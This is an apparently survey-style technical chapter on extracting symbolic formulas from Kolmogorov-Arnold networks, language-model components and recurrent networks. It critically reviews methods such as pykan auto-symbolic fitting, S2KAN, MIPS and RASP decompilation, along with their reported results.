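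Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, compared 25 symbolic regression methods and found that none was best on every dataset, but they did not include AI Feynman. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) extends AI Feynman's approach with more accurate networks and applies one fixed configuration to all 120 equations in their original, easier form. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies AI Feynman to the Moon's motion and lists its reliance on experts to choose the coordinate system as a remaining limitation, since a formula that separates in one set of coordinates may not separate in another.

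## Fitting formulas to the edges of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is already split into functions of one variable, one on each connection, or edge, whereas AI Feynman has to test whether a function splits into simpler ones. In the basic design, the network's only other operation is addition. A researcher can therefore look for a formula one edge at a time, which takes far fewer trials than searching over whole formulas. However, a function can match its edge well and still be the wrong choice for the network.

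KANs are usually trained directly on data. To distill part of an ordinary network this way, a researcher would first have to train a KAN on that part's recorded inputs and outputs, and the KAN's errors would add to those of the formula.

### Layers and edge functions

For inputs x₁ to xₙ, output j of a KAN layer is

y_j = φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(xₙ)

where each φ is the function on one edge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, build each edge function from a fixed curve and a spline:

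φ(x) = w_b·x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s·[c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …]

Each B is a smooth bump made of cubic pieces that is zero outside a short stretch of the input range. Training adjusts the two weights w and the heights c of the bumps. If the range has 10 intervals, there are 13 bumps, so the edge has 15 adjustable numbers. A list of layer sizes describes the whole network. For example, a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 edges.

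The design is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region equals a two-layer network of this kind with 2n + 1 hidden nodes. The theorem has limited practical use because the edge functions it provides can be too jagged to learn. Liu and colleagues use smooth functions and allow more layers, in the hope that most functions in science have a smooth representation. A smooth edge function may still be missing from an operator library.

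Since the network can only add, it has to express multiplication and division through functions of one variable. Liu and colleagues describe three cases that their trained networks learned:

| Function | Form on the edges of a KAN | Functions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xy | ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2 | square |
| x/y, both positive | exp(log(x) − log(y)) | log, exp |
| (u + v)/(1 + uv) | tanh(artanh(u) + artanh(v)) | tanh and its inverse |

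The last row is the relativistic addition of velocities. Liu and colleagues expected it to need five layers, but their pruned networks had two, and they use this identity to explain the difference. All three functions need only arithmetic when written as expression trees, so PySR's default library can express them. A library for the edges of a KAN needs different functions, which a library that works well for evolutionary search may lack.

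*KAN 2.0* (2024) reduces this problem by adding nodes that multiply their inputs. When trained on xy, a network with such nodes uses one of them, and all its edge functions are straight lines. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) also adds multiplication nodes, because they are easier to interpret than sums of squares.

*KAN 2.0* also suggests supplying useful quantities as extra inputs. Its example is the relativistic mass m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²). A KAN compiled from this formula has five edges. A network trained with β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²) as extra inputs needed only two. However, γ already provides most of the answer, since m = m₀γ. A second network, trained from a different random start, had three edges and a loss of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the first. It also used β, probably because γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds.

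### Auto-symbolic fitting

Liu and colleagues published a Python package, pykan, that turns a trained KAN into a formula. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train the KAN with a penalty that shrinks unneeded edge functions. Then remove every hidden node whose incoming functions, or whose outgoing functions, all have an average size below 0.01.
2. Run the network on the data and record the inputs x and outputs y of each remaining edge.
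3. For every function f in the library, fit y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d. The program tries a grid of values for a and b, finds c and d by linear regression, and repeats the search on a new grid.
4. Rank the functions by R², if desired with a penalty for complicated ones, and put the best one on the edge.
5. Train the constants a, b, c and d of all edges together on the original data.
6. Combine the edge functions into one formula.

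The penalty in step 1 combines the average size of the edge functions with their entropy, which is low when a few edges account for most of the total size. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained without the entropy term kept many duplicate functions.

According to the pykan documentation page *kan package*, the automatic version of steps 3 and 4 searches a and b between −10 and 10 by default and always uses the top-ranked function. The user can pass a shorter library. The documented version has no setting for a minimum R², so every edge receives a formula, even if nothing in the library fits it well.

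Liu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). They start with a [2, 5, 1] KAN. After training with the penalty, four of the five hidden nodes are unnecessary, and pruning leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three edges. Their curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Once the user has put these functions on the edges, further training brings the error down to machine precision, and the program prints

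1.0·e^(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x))

The constants matter because one edge can undo a scale or shift applied by a neighbouring edge. If the hidden node holds u = 2(sin(πx) + y²) + 3, the last edge can compute exp((u − 3)/2), and the output is still exp(sin(πx) + y²). The fit therefore has to work for an exponential of any scale and position.

With a library of 25 functions, fitting the three edges separately takes 75 fits, while trying every combination would take 25³ = 15,625. In this example the near-zero final error confirms that the choices were right, but the error would be harder to interpret with noisy data.

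### A formula for knots

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a problem from knot theory. A knot's signature is an even whole number that does not change when the knot is deformed. Researchers at DeepMind had used an ordinary neural network to find that the signature depends mainly on three geometric quantities, λ, μ_r and μ_i. Mathematicians then identified a simple expression that correlates strongly with it. Liu and colleagues trained KANs on the same three quantities:

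| Source of the formula | Accuracy | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind: λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% | 0.946 |
| [3, 1] KAN, automatic | 62.6% | 0.837 |
| [3, 1, 1] KAN, automatic | 71.9% | 0.871 |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, automatic | 84.0% | 0.947 |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN, fitted to a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 0.946 |
| Two [3, 1] KANs, one divided by the other | 77.8% | 0.925 |

The automatic formula from the [3, 2, 1] network is slightly more accurate than DeepMind's, but it is very hard to read. It puts sines, tangents, an arctangent and further exponentials inside an exponential. Its values agree with those of DeepMind's formula with an R² of 0.997, so it is nearly the same function in an unrecognizable form. Liu and colleagues obtained something familiar only by assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials:

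4.76λμ_r/(3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²)

This formula has the same form as DeepMind's, except for the term 3.09μ_i and the unequal coefficients. The result depended heavily on the assumption, and Liu and colleagues already knew the formula they hoped to find.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks to distinguish real combinations of 18 knot quantities from shuffled ones. One group of networks had edge functions that looked like logarithms, which gave −log(V) + log(μ_r) + log(λ) = 0, or V = μ_rλ, where V is the cusp volume. This relation is true by definition, and they say the experiment found nothing new.

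### Formulas for localized electrons

Liu and colleagues' physics example concerns electrons in irregular materials. Some quantum states spread through the whole material, while others are localized, meaning confined to a small region. In certain models, an exact formula, called the mobility edge, separates the two kinds. The researchers trained KANs to classify simulated states and then looked for the formula of the boundary. They present the example through a hypothetical user who does not know the answer.

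In one model, the boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. Most edge functions looked straight or parabolic, so the user restricted the library to linear and quadratic functions. The automatic fit classified 99.0 percent of states correctly. After division by the coefficient of αE, its formula is

αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + 0.07E² + 0.03E + 0.17α² + 0.04α = 0

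The main terms are right, but the constant is off by 0.59. The E² and α² terms are probably a side effect of how the network multiplies. With only linear and quadratic edges, it has to get αE by squaring a sum, which also produces E² and α² terms that other edges have to cancel.

A second model has the boundary E + e^p − λ·cosh(p) = 0, where cosh(p) = (e^p + e^(−p))/2 and p sets how quickly the coupling between sites weakens with distance. The results were:

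| Formula | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Theory | 98.6% |
| Automatic fit with a large library | 97.1% |
| Functions chosen by hand, with cosh for p | 96.9% |
| Functions chosen by hand, only linear and quadratic | 95.4% |

The automatic formula places E inside an arctangent and a tanh, although the true boundary is linear in E. It is still more accurate than the formula with the correct function of p, so choosing by accuracy would select the wrong one. The hand-made formula with cosh does not match the theory either. It contains the term

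2572.45·(−0.05λ + 0.95·cosh(0.11p + 0.4) − 1)²

because squaring a sum is again the network's only way to multiply λ by a function of p. A multiplication node could have formed that product directly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that more work by hand gives simpler but slightly less accurate formulas. The comparison supports this, but the hypothetical user's guess of cosh is convenient, and the paper does not test whether someone who did not know the theory would make it.

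### Why a good match can be the wrong function

With free constants, many library functions can approximate one another on a short interval. If an edge computes x² for inputs between −1 and 1, the function 2.14 − 2.15·cos(x) matches it with an R² of 0.9995. Replacing cos(x) with cos(x/2) and refitting the constants raises the R² to 0.99997, and slower cosines fit even better, because cos(ax) is almost exactly 1 − a²x²/2 when a is small. A small error in the learned spline is enough to make a cosine fit better than x². Outside the interval, the difference is obvious, with the first cosine formula giving 4.3 instead of 9 at x = 3.

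Straight lines are even easier to match, because every smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough interval where its slope isn't zero. This may be why arctangents appeared in the automatic formula for the mobility edge.

A complexity penalty would favour x² over the cosine, but Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) switched the penalty off in their experiments for *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They argue that when several functions fit almost equally well, complexity values set by hand decide the result and can favour a simpler function that is wrong. They also point out that the search for a and b can end in different local optima, so a new random seed or spline grid can change which function is selected.

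Small errors can grow in later layers. At x = 1, the formula with cos(x) is 0.02 too low. If the next edge computes exp(10u), its output is about 18 percent too low. The R² for the first edge does not reflect this growth because it measures only how well the formula fits that edge.

The learned edge functions may also be complicated even when the target function is simple. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN on sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15. The network had one multiplication node and two edges, so it could have learned sin(x) on one edge and 1/x on the other, but it could also have learned e^(x/10)·sin(x) and e^(−x/10)/x, or infinitely many other pairs with the same product. The trained network predicted accurately, yet neither edge function was close to a single scaled and shifted function from a small library containing both sine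 and 1/x. Better curve fitting cannot solve this, because the splines themselves have complicated shapes.

*Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces the curve fitting with a language model that works from images of the edge functions. It still handles each edge separately, so the difficulty with later layers and unnatural pairs remains.

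### Testing each function inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues choose functions by their effect on the whole network. Their greedy method works as follows:

1. Select the most important edge that still has a spline.
2. Put a library function on that edge, train the whole network for 100 steps, and measure its prediction error on a small validation set. Then restore the network and try the next function.
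3. Keep the function that gave the lowest error.
4. Repeat until every edge has a formula.

The short training lets the other edges adapt to each candidate. A function that matches its own edge well but disrupts later layers will usually rank below one that works better in the network. This requires a lot of computation. With 25 library functions, each edge needs 2,500 training steps, so a network with 20 edges needs 50,000, compared with 200 for an ordinary training stage in their experiments.

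They also tested a version that needs less computation, in which every edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions. Training adjusts the weights, and the program gradually removes the functions with the lowest weights until each edge has five left. The greedy method then tests only those five.

The experiments covered 10 equations from the Feynman collection, with up to 2,000 training points for each. All networks had one hidden layer with two multiplication nodes. The library contained powers, roots, reciprocals, exp, log, trigonometric functions and their inverses, tanh and its inverse, absolute value, sign and a bell curve. Sovrano and colleagues varied network width, penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds, one at a time.

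They also tested separate fitting and the greedy method on FastKAN, which replaces the splines with bell-shaped bumps and which Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also used as the starting point for the network in KAN-SR. These are the median test errors for five of the equations:

| Equation | Splines, edges fitted separately | FastKAN, edges fitted separately | Splines, greedy | FastKAN, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
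| Friction | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Kinetic energy | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Gravity | 0.099 | 0.0011 | 0.00025 | 0.00034 |
| Relativistic mass | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.0024 | 0.0013 |
| Bohr magneton | 0.00022 | 0.00003 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 |

A greedy version had the lowest median error on seven of the 10 equations. FastKAN with separately fitted edges was best on the other three, including the Bohr magneton, so the shape of the learned curves matters as well as how the functions are chosen. The greedy method was steadier. Its error on the kinetic energy equation averaged 0.74 over three random seeds at one setting, compared with 1,310 for separately fitted edges.

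The largest improvement, a 99.8 percent reduction in error for friction, reflects the weakness of separate fitting as much as the strength of the new method. The friction law F = μN is a product of two variables, which a single multiplication node with straight-line edges can express. If both variables range evenly from 1 to 5, the product has a variance of about 26. A median error of 9.49 then means that the formulas from separately fitted edges typically missed more than a third of the variation in the product.

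The mixture version was less reliable. At the standard setting, it had no successful runs for kinetic energy or gravity. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the pruning removed useful functions before the weights had settled.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about recovering formulas. The greedy method involves far more training than separate fitting, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. They also measured prediction error rather than how often the recovered formula was correct. A lower error makes a correct formula more likely, but the more accurate of two formulas can still have the wrong functions, as in the mobility edge example.

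### Measuring how symbolic a network is

A researcher may want to know whether the edges of a trained KAN have short formulas at all. Bagrow and Bongard introduced a measure for this, which they call symbolic fidelity: the share of active edges that a short formula can approximate within a tolerance. To calculate it, they specify four things:

- An edge is active if the variance of its output is more than 1 percent of the variance of the sum it feeds into. Its variance must also exceed a tiny fraction of the variance of the network's output.
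- The evaluation library lists the allowed functions. For most of their experiments it contains x, x² and sine, each with free scales and shifts.
- The budget J is the maximum number of library functions in the formula for one edge.
- The tolerance ε limits the typical error of the formula to a fraction ε of the edge's standard deviation. This is the same as requiring an R² of at least 1 − ε², so a tolerance of 0.1 means 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01 means 0.9999.

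In practice, the search covers only sums of library functions, not products or nested formulas, so it may miss some short formulas. For the network trained on sin(x)/x, the library also included 1/x. With J = 1 and ε = 0.01, the network's symbolic fidelity was zero out of two edges.

A high score does not establish which functions the edges compute. For example, both x² and a low-frequency cosine fit an edge that computes x² between −1 and 1 within the stricter tolerance. The score also measures each edge's fit separately, and Bagrow and Bongard caution that a network with a perfect score can still have a cumbersome overall formula.

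### Symbolic terms during training

Bagrow and Bongard designed S2KAN, short for Softly Symbolified KAN, to avoid unnatural edge functions by making library functions available while the network is still learning. Each edge function is a sum of three kinds of terms:

φ(x) = Σ z·c·(library function) + Σ z·c·(sine, cosine or polynomial term) + z·(spline)

Each z is a gate that is either 0 or 1 in the finished network, and each c is a trained coefficient. The spline is a dense fallback, a flexible curve that can fit what the other terms cannot and can sometimes substitute for a missing operator.

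Gradient descent cannot adjust a gate that is only on or off, so during training each gate takes a random value from 0 to 1, with an adjustable probability of being exactly 0. Gates for symbolic terms start with about an 83 percent chance of being open, and gates for splines with about 65 percent. After training, the program keeps the terms whose gates have more than a 50 percent chance of being open.

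The quantity that training minimizes is

½·ln(MSE) + β·k·ln(n)/(2n)

where MSE is the mean squared error, n is the number of training examples and k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates. A symbolic term counts as one parameter and a spline as 15. The researcher sets β, which controls the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and the 659 training examples in the concrete experiment below, a symbolic term is worth keeping if it lowers the mean squared error by about 1 percent. A spline has to lower it by about 14 percent.

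The terms have less freedom than in auto-symbolic fitting because they lack the constants a and b inside the function. An edge can contain 3·sin(x) but not sin(πx). The network can represent sin(πx) only if an earlier layer multiplies x by π or the spline fits the curve.

On sin(x)/x, S2KAN put recognizable functions on both edges, giving it a symbolic fidelity of 100 percent. This was a favourable test because S2KAN's library contained both sine and 1/x.

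Bagrow and Bongard also compared S2KAN with an ordinary KAN on four sets of measurements, with β = 1. The table gives medians over 30 training runs, and symbolic fidelity for J = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Target | R², KAN | R², S2KAN | Active functions, KAN | Active functions, S2KAN | Fidelity, KAN | Fidelity, S2KAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 448 | 61 | 0.0% | 77.8% |
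| Noise from an airfoil | 0.911 | 0.912 | 30 | 26 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 25 | 16 | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 30 | 16 | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The concrete result is the most striking, because S2KAN used 61 edge functions instead of 448, with no splines, and its R² fell by only 0.021. However, the ordinary KAN was trained without a penalty or pruning, so it kept all 448 of the edges it started with. A KAN pruned as Liu and colleagues recommend would be smaller. Gates alone can also remove edges from a KAN, as in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which trains the gates together with the network. The table therefore shows that a much smaller network can do nearly as well, but not how much of the reduction comes from the symbolic terms.

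Bagrow and Bongard also checked whether the predictions made physical sense. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the ordinary KAN predicted that concrete from 63.5 percent of recipes would lose more than 1 megapascal of strength at some point as it aged, compared with 8.8 percent for S2KAN. The smaller network, S2KAN, thus made more plausible predictions, although its test error was higher.

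Its formula is still not a general law of how concrete behaves. In the network they examined, the largest contribution to the effect of age comes from a straight line plus two sine or cosine terms, applied to a linear function of the logarithm of age. Over the ages in the data, this contribution rises and gradually levels off, as it should, but nothing in the formula keeps it from falling at greater ages.

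A network can also have high symbolic fidelity but poor accuracy. A single S2KAN edge fitted the test function sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1 almost perfectly. With a hidden layer of three addition nodes and one multiplication node, the median R² fell to 0.80, even though the median symbolic fidelity was 100 percent for formulas of two terms. The ordinary KAN of the same shape had an R² of 1.0000 and a fidelity of 12.5 percent.

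The penalty did the most damage in a simulated ecosystem with a plant, a herbivore and a carnivore. Its populations change chaotically, which means that two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they do so, and it is 0.00814 for the true equations. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks to predict the next state from the current one, then ran them forward on their own predictions. The table gives medians over 10 training runs, with symbolic fidelity for J = 3 and ε = 0.01:

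| Network | Parameters | One-step error | Lyapunov exponent | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAN | 405 | 0.000050 | 0.00666 | 87.8% |
| S2KAN, β = 0 | 288.5 | 0.000051 | 0.00688 | 95.5% |
| S2KAN, β = 0.1 | 177.5 | 0.000088 | 0.00664 | 94.3% |
| S2KAN, β = 1 | 87.5 | 0.000271 | 0.00001 | 100% |

With the strongest penalty, every active edge in the typical network had a short formula, and the one-step error was still small. But the exponent was practically zero, so the network was no longer chaotic. A missing operator is an unlikely cause, because all three S2KAN versions used the same library, which included a fraction chosen to suit the true equations. Results varied a lot between runs. At β = 0.1, at least a quarter of the networks had an exponent near or below zero, while at β = 1 some stayed chaotic.

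Compression did not have this effect on the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics. Setting β = 1 cut the parameters from 720 to 287.5 and the one-step error from 0.0141 to 0.0032, and the median exponent stayed within 0.001 of the true value. However, one of the 10 networks settled into the wrong long-run behaviour.

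## Formulas fitted to language models and recurrent networks

Nobody has a good guess about which operators a formula for part of a language model will need, whereas a physicist can guess that a formula for a particle simulation will need division and powers of the distance. Researchers have tried standard mathematical operators, logical operators and operators from programming languages, and the results depend heavily on whether the operators suit how the network represents its data.

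### A small language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to study Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They asked it to add or multiply two three-digit numbers, count the ones in a string of six binary digits, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A short program extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula connecting it to the numbers in the question. The component was therefore the entire model, including any steps it wrote out before answering, along with the extraction program. PySR selected these formulas, where ε is a small constant:

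| Task | Correct formula | Selected formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₁·(1/(x₀ − 70.16) + 1.07 − ε·(1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80) + x₁)) + x₀ |
| Multiplication | x₀x₁ | x₁·(1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀)) + x₀) |
| Counting | x₀ + … + x₅ | (1.67 − 0.11x₀)·(x₁ + x₂ + (x₁(x₀ + 1.43) − 2.50)(x₂ − 0.53)(x₀ + x₃ − 2.15)) |
| Temperature | 1.8x₀ + 32 | 1/((x₀ − 168.86)(x₀ − 129.65)) + x₀/(x₀ − 51.87) + 33.79 |

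Two of these formulas seem to be misprinted. The plus sign before the last x₀ in the addition formula was added here, because multiplying by x₀ there would give something close to a product. The temperature formula converts 30°C to 32°F instead of 86°F, so it is probably missing a term close to 1.8x₀.

Tan and colleagues report that the correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting. They take the longer selected formulas as a sign that the model is mostly right but makes some systematic errors.

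The extra inverse and sine terms probably reflect the library more than how the model calculates. The search used SymTorch's default library, {+, ×, inverse, sine, exp}, which lacks remainders and rounding down, the operations that pick out a decimal digit. As in the particle experiments, an argument limit also kept the search from scaling a variable inside sine or exp. It could use sin(x₀), which repeats every 6.28 units, but not sin(0.628x₀), which repeats every ten and so depends only on the last digit.

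In the multiplication formula, for example, the sine term with the published constants is 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀)). Its absolute value is below 4 for every three-digit x₀ except 132, 223, 842 and 933, where it is in the hundreds or higher. The sines of these four numbers happen to be almost exactly 1.66/31.3, but the numbers have nothing else in common arithmetically. The formula is therefore close to x₀x₁ except at these four values, most likely because the sample contained a very wrong answer at one or more of them. The temperature formula has a similar spike at 52 degrees, where x₀/(x₀ − 51.87) equals 400.

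A few bad answers can have this much influence because PySR normally minimizes squared error. If a model is exactly right on most questions, nearly all of the error comes from the exceptions, and a longer formula that fits some of them can beat the correct one. An exception may also come from the extraction program picking the wrong number from a reply. Asking the model for many products of 132 would show whether it has trouble with that number. Repeating the search on fresh questions would also help. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports 50 independent searches on one trained multilayer perceptron and how often each part of a formula appeared.

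The counting formula is poor. It ignores the last two digits and gives −4.8 for the string 000000. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to theoretical results that transformers with limited precision cannot, in general, count exactly over inputs of any length, but those results do not explain this failure because every string had six digits.

### Operators that match the model's numbers

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens (the pieces of text it processes), and feed-forward layers, which are multilayer perceptrons that process each token separately. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how single feed-forward neurons handle arithmetic in four larger models, including Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers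 matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to simple patterns, such as a number being in a certain range or having a certain remainder. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Writing that range as a formula takes two comparison operators, and SymTorch's default library has none.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in several models. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 but replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, which has the same last digit as 773, the sum of 261 and 512. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The groups are broad,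 with about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer belonging to at least one, and the main tests used only sums without carrying. Still, the results suggest that an operator library for this kind of component should include remainders and rounding down.

Sines can work too, provided that they have the right periods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a formula to the activations that represent a number a in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Every activation is a weighted sum of nine terms:

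a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a generalized helix because it combines circles with a straight line. They did not search over forms. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from a frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations, where these were strong, and added 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. They then fitted the weights by linear regression.

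To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced that number's activations with the ones the formula gives for a, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They compared this with inserting the original activations, a version reduced to nine principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), and a polynomial with nine terms:

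| Task | Original | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a/5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| 1.5a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of the information the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For division and multiplication, the principal components do better than the helix, which means the activations contain useful structure that the nine terms miss.

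Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted sums of cosines with the same periods to the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons. With the fitted values, the model performed roughly 75 percent as well as with the real ones. Each fit has 27 constants, so the formulas are not short, but they all have the same form. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b).

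The remainder-based and cosine-based accounts may describe the same neurons, since the models in the two studies overlap. For whole numbers, a sine and cosine of period 10 together carry the same information as the remainder after division by 10. A good fit with one set of operators therefore does not rule out the other.

### Replacing feed-forward layers

Tan and colleagues also tested whether formulas can replace part of a language model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 28 feed-forward layers, each of which maps 1,536 numbers to another 1,536. That is far too many for PySR, so they reduced the inputs to 32 principal components and the outputs to 8. They then searched for eight formulas per layer, using 6,000 recorded examples and SymTorch's default operator library.

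They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always chose among 10 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. After distilling every layer separately, they ranked the layers by how much each replacement raised perplexity and replaced them in that order, starting with the smallest increase. One control removed the same layers, and another kept the original layers but compressed their inputs and outputs to the same principal components.

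| Layers changed | Increase with formulas | Increase with compression only | Increase with layers removed | Speed gain with formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

For a single layer, compression alone lowers performance as much as compression plus formulas, so reducing the dimensions accounts for nearly all of the drop. But removing the layer lowers performance by only 0.565, and the formulas avoid about a fifth of that. With more layers, the formulas perform better than the compressed original layers, perhaps because PySR fitted the formulas to compressed inputs, while the original layers were trained on uncompressed ones.

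The formulas failed badly on the model's second layer. Compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. Tan and colleagues list the fixed operator set as a limitation of the experiment. A missing operator could have caused the failure, as could a formula that divides by nearly zero on text outside the sample.

The speed gains are modest. Tan and colleagues show that the versions with one to four replaced layers are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but they claim this for up to seven, which their measurements don't support. With five layers replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct processes 6,048 at the same perplexity.

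The experiment provides very little insight into how the model works. Each input to a formula is a weighted mixture of 1,536 activations with no known meaning, so even a short formula is hard to interpret. The greedy selection also favours layers that could be removed with little effect on the model's performance.

### Recurrent networks as programs

Fitting is easier to judge when a component works with whole numbers or bits, because a formula is then either exactly right or wrong. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used this in a method called MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network processes a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state h, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. One function computes the new state from the old state and the current item, and another computes the output from the state. MIPS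 has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that is 100 percent accurate on the test data.
2. Simplify its weights with transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged, and round weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states and convert them into bits or integers.
4. Write both functions as lookup tables and search for short formulas that reproduce them.

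The third step works because the states often form regular patterns. If a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the program can work with 1, 2, 4 and 5. When a network learned to add binary numbers, its states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. These turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. With input digits c and d and carry b, MIPS found

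new digit = b XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the standard method for adding binary numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones outside the test data.

MIPS uses different operator libraries for bits and integers. AND, OR and NOT can express every function of a fixed number of bits, so a correct Boolean formula always exists, and MIPS returns the shortest one among its candidates. For integers, it first tries a linear formula, then uses AI Feynman to enumerate formulas of up to six symbols, with operators that include addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainder, absolute value and a test for zero.

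The simplification in the second step can matter as much as the operators. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS without simplification produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With simplification, it produced a program for the same network behaviour that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that the networks could not learn perfectly, so all of MIPS's 30 failures happened while extracting a program from a working network.

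The MIPS paper describes two main causes of failure. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no exact formula existed. This happened when the task was to subtract one absolute value from another, even though the library had both operators. In other cases, the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of separate states, as when finding the most frequent number. Missing operators do not seem to be the main problem. MIPS solved running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, although its library included the remainder operator.

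### Programs for transformers

Michaud and colleagues named transformers as a next step. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier tokens and combining information from them. The translation is exact only if a linear operation can replace the network's normalization steps, and the resulting program can be enormous. The method therefore removes every line that hardly affects the output and, where possible, replaces learned operations with simple ones from a library. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's predictions match the network's on at least 90 percent of inputs.

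For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced 16,201,616 lines to three. The program obtained from a network that copies strings without repeated characters uses only library operations. It labels each position with the character before it, then finds the position whose label matches the current character and outputs the character there.

When no library operation fits, Huang and colleagues keep the learned operation as a dense fallback and inspect its inputs and outputs. In a program for sorting numbers, one such operation picks the strongest of several candidates. The library contains an operation that does this, but the learned one also produces an end marker when no candidate stands out, which may be why the library operation did not fit.

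Decompilation succeeded for all eight of the algorithmic tasks on which networks still worked on inputs longer than those in their training, and for nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed for every network that did not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues conclude that those networks probably contain no short program. That is plausible, but the method can also fail for technical reasons. For strings of brackets nested up to a fixed depth, it worked at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, because the normalization steps could not be made linear.

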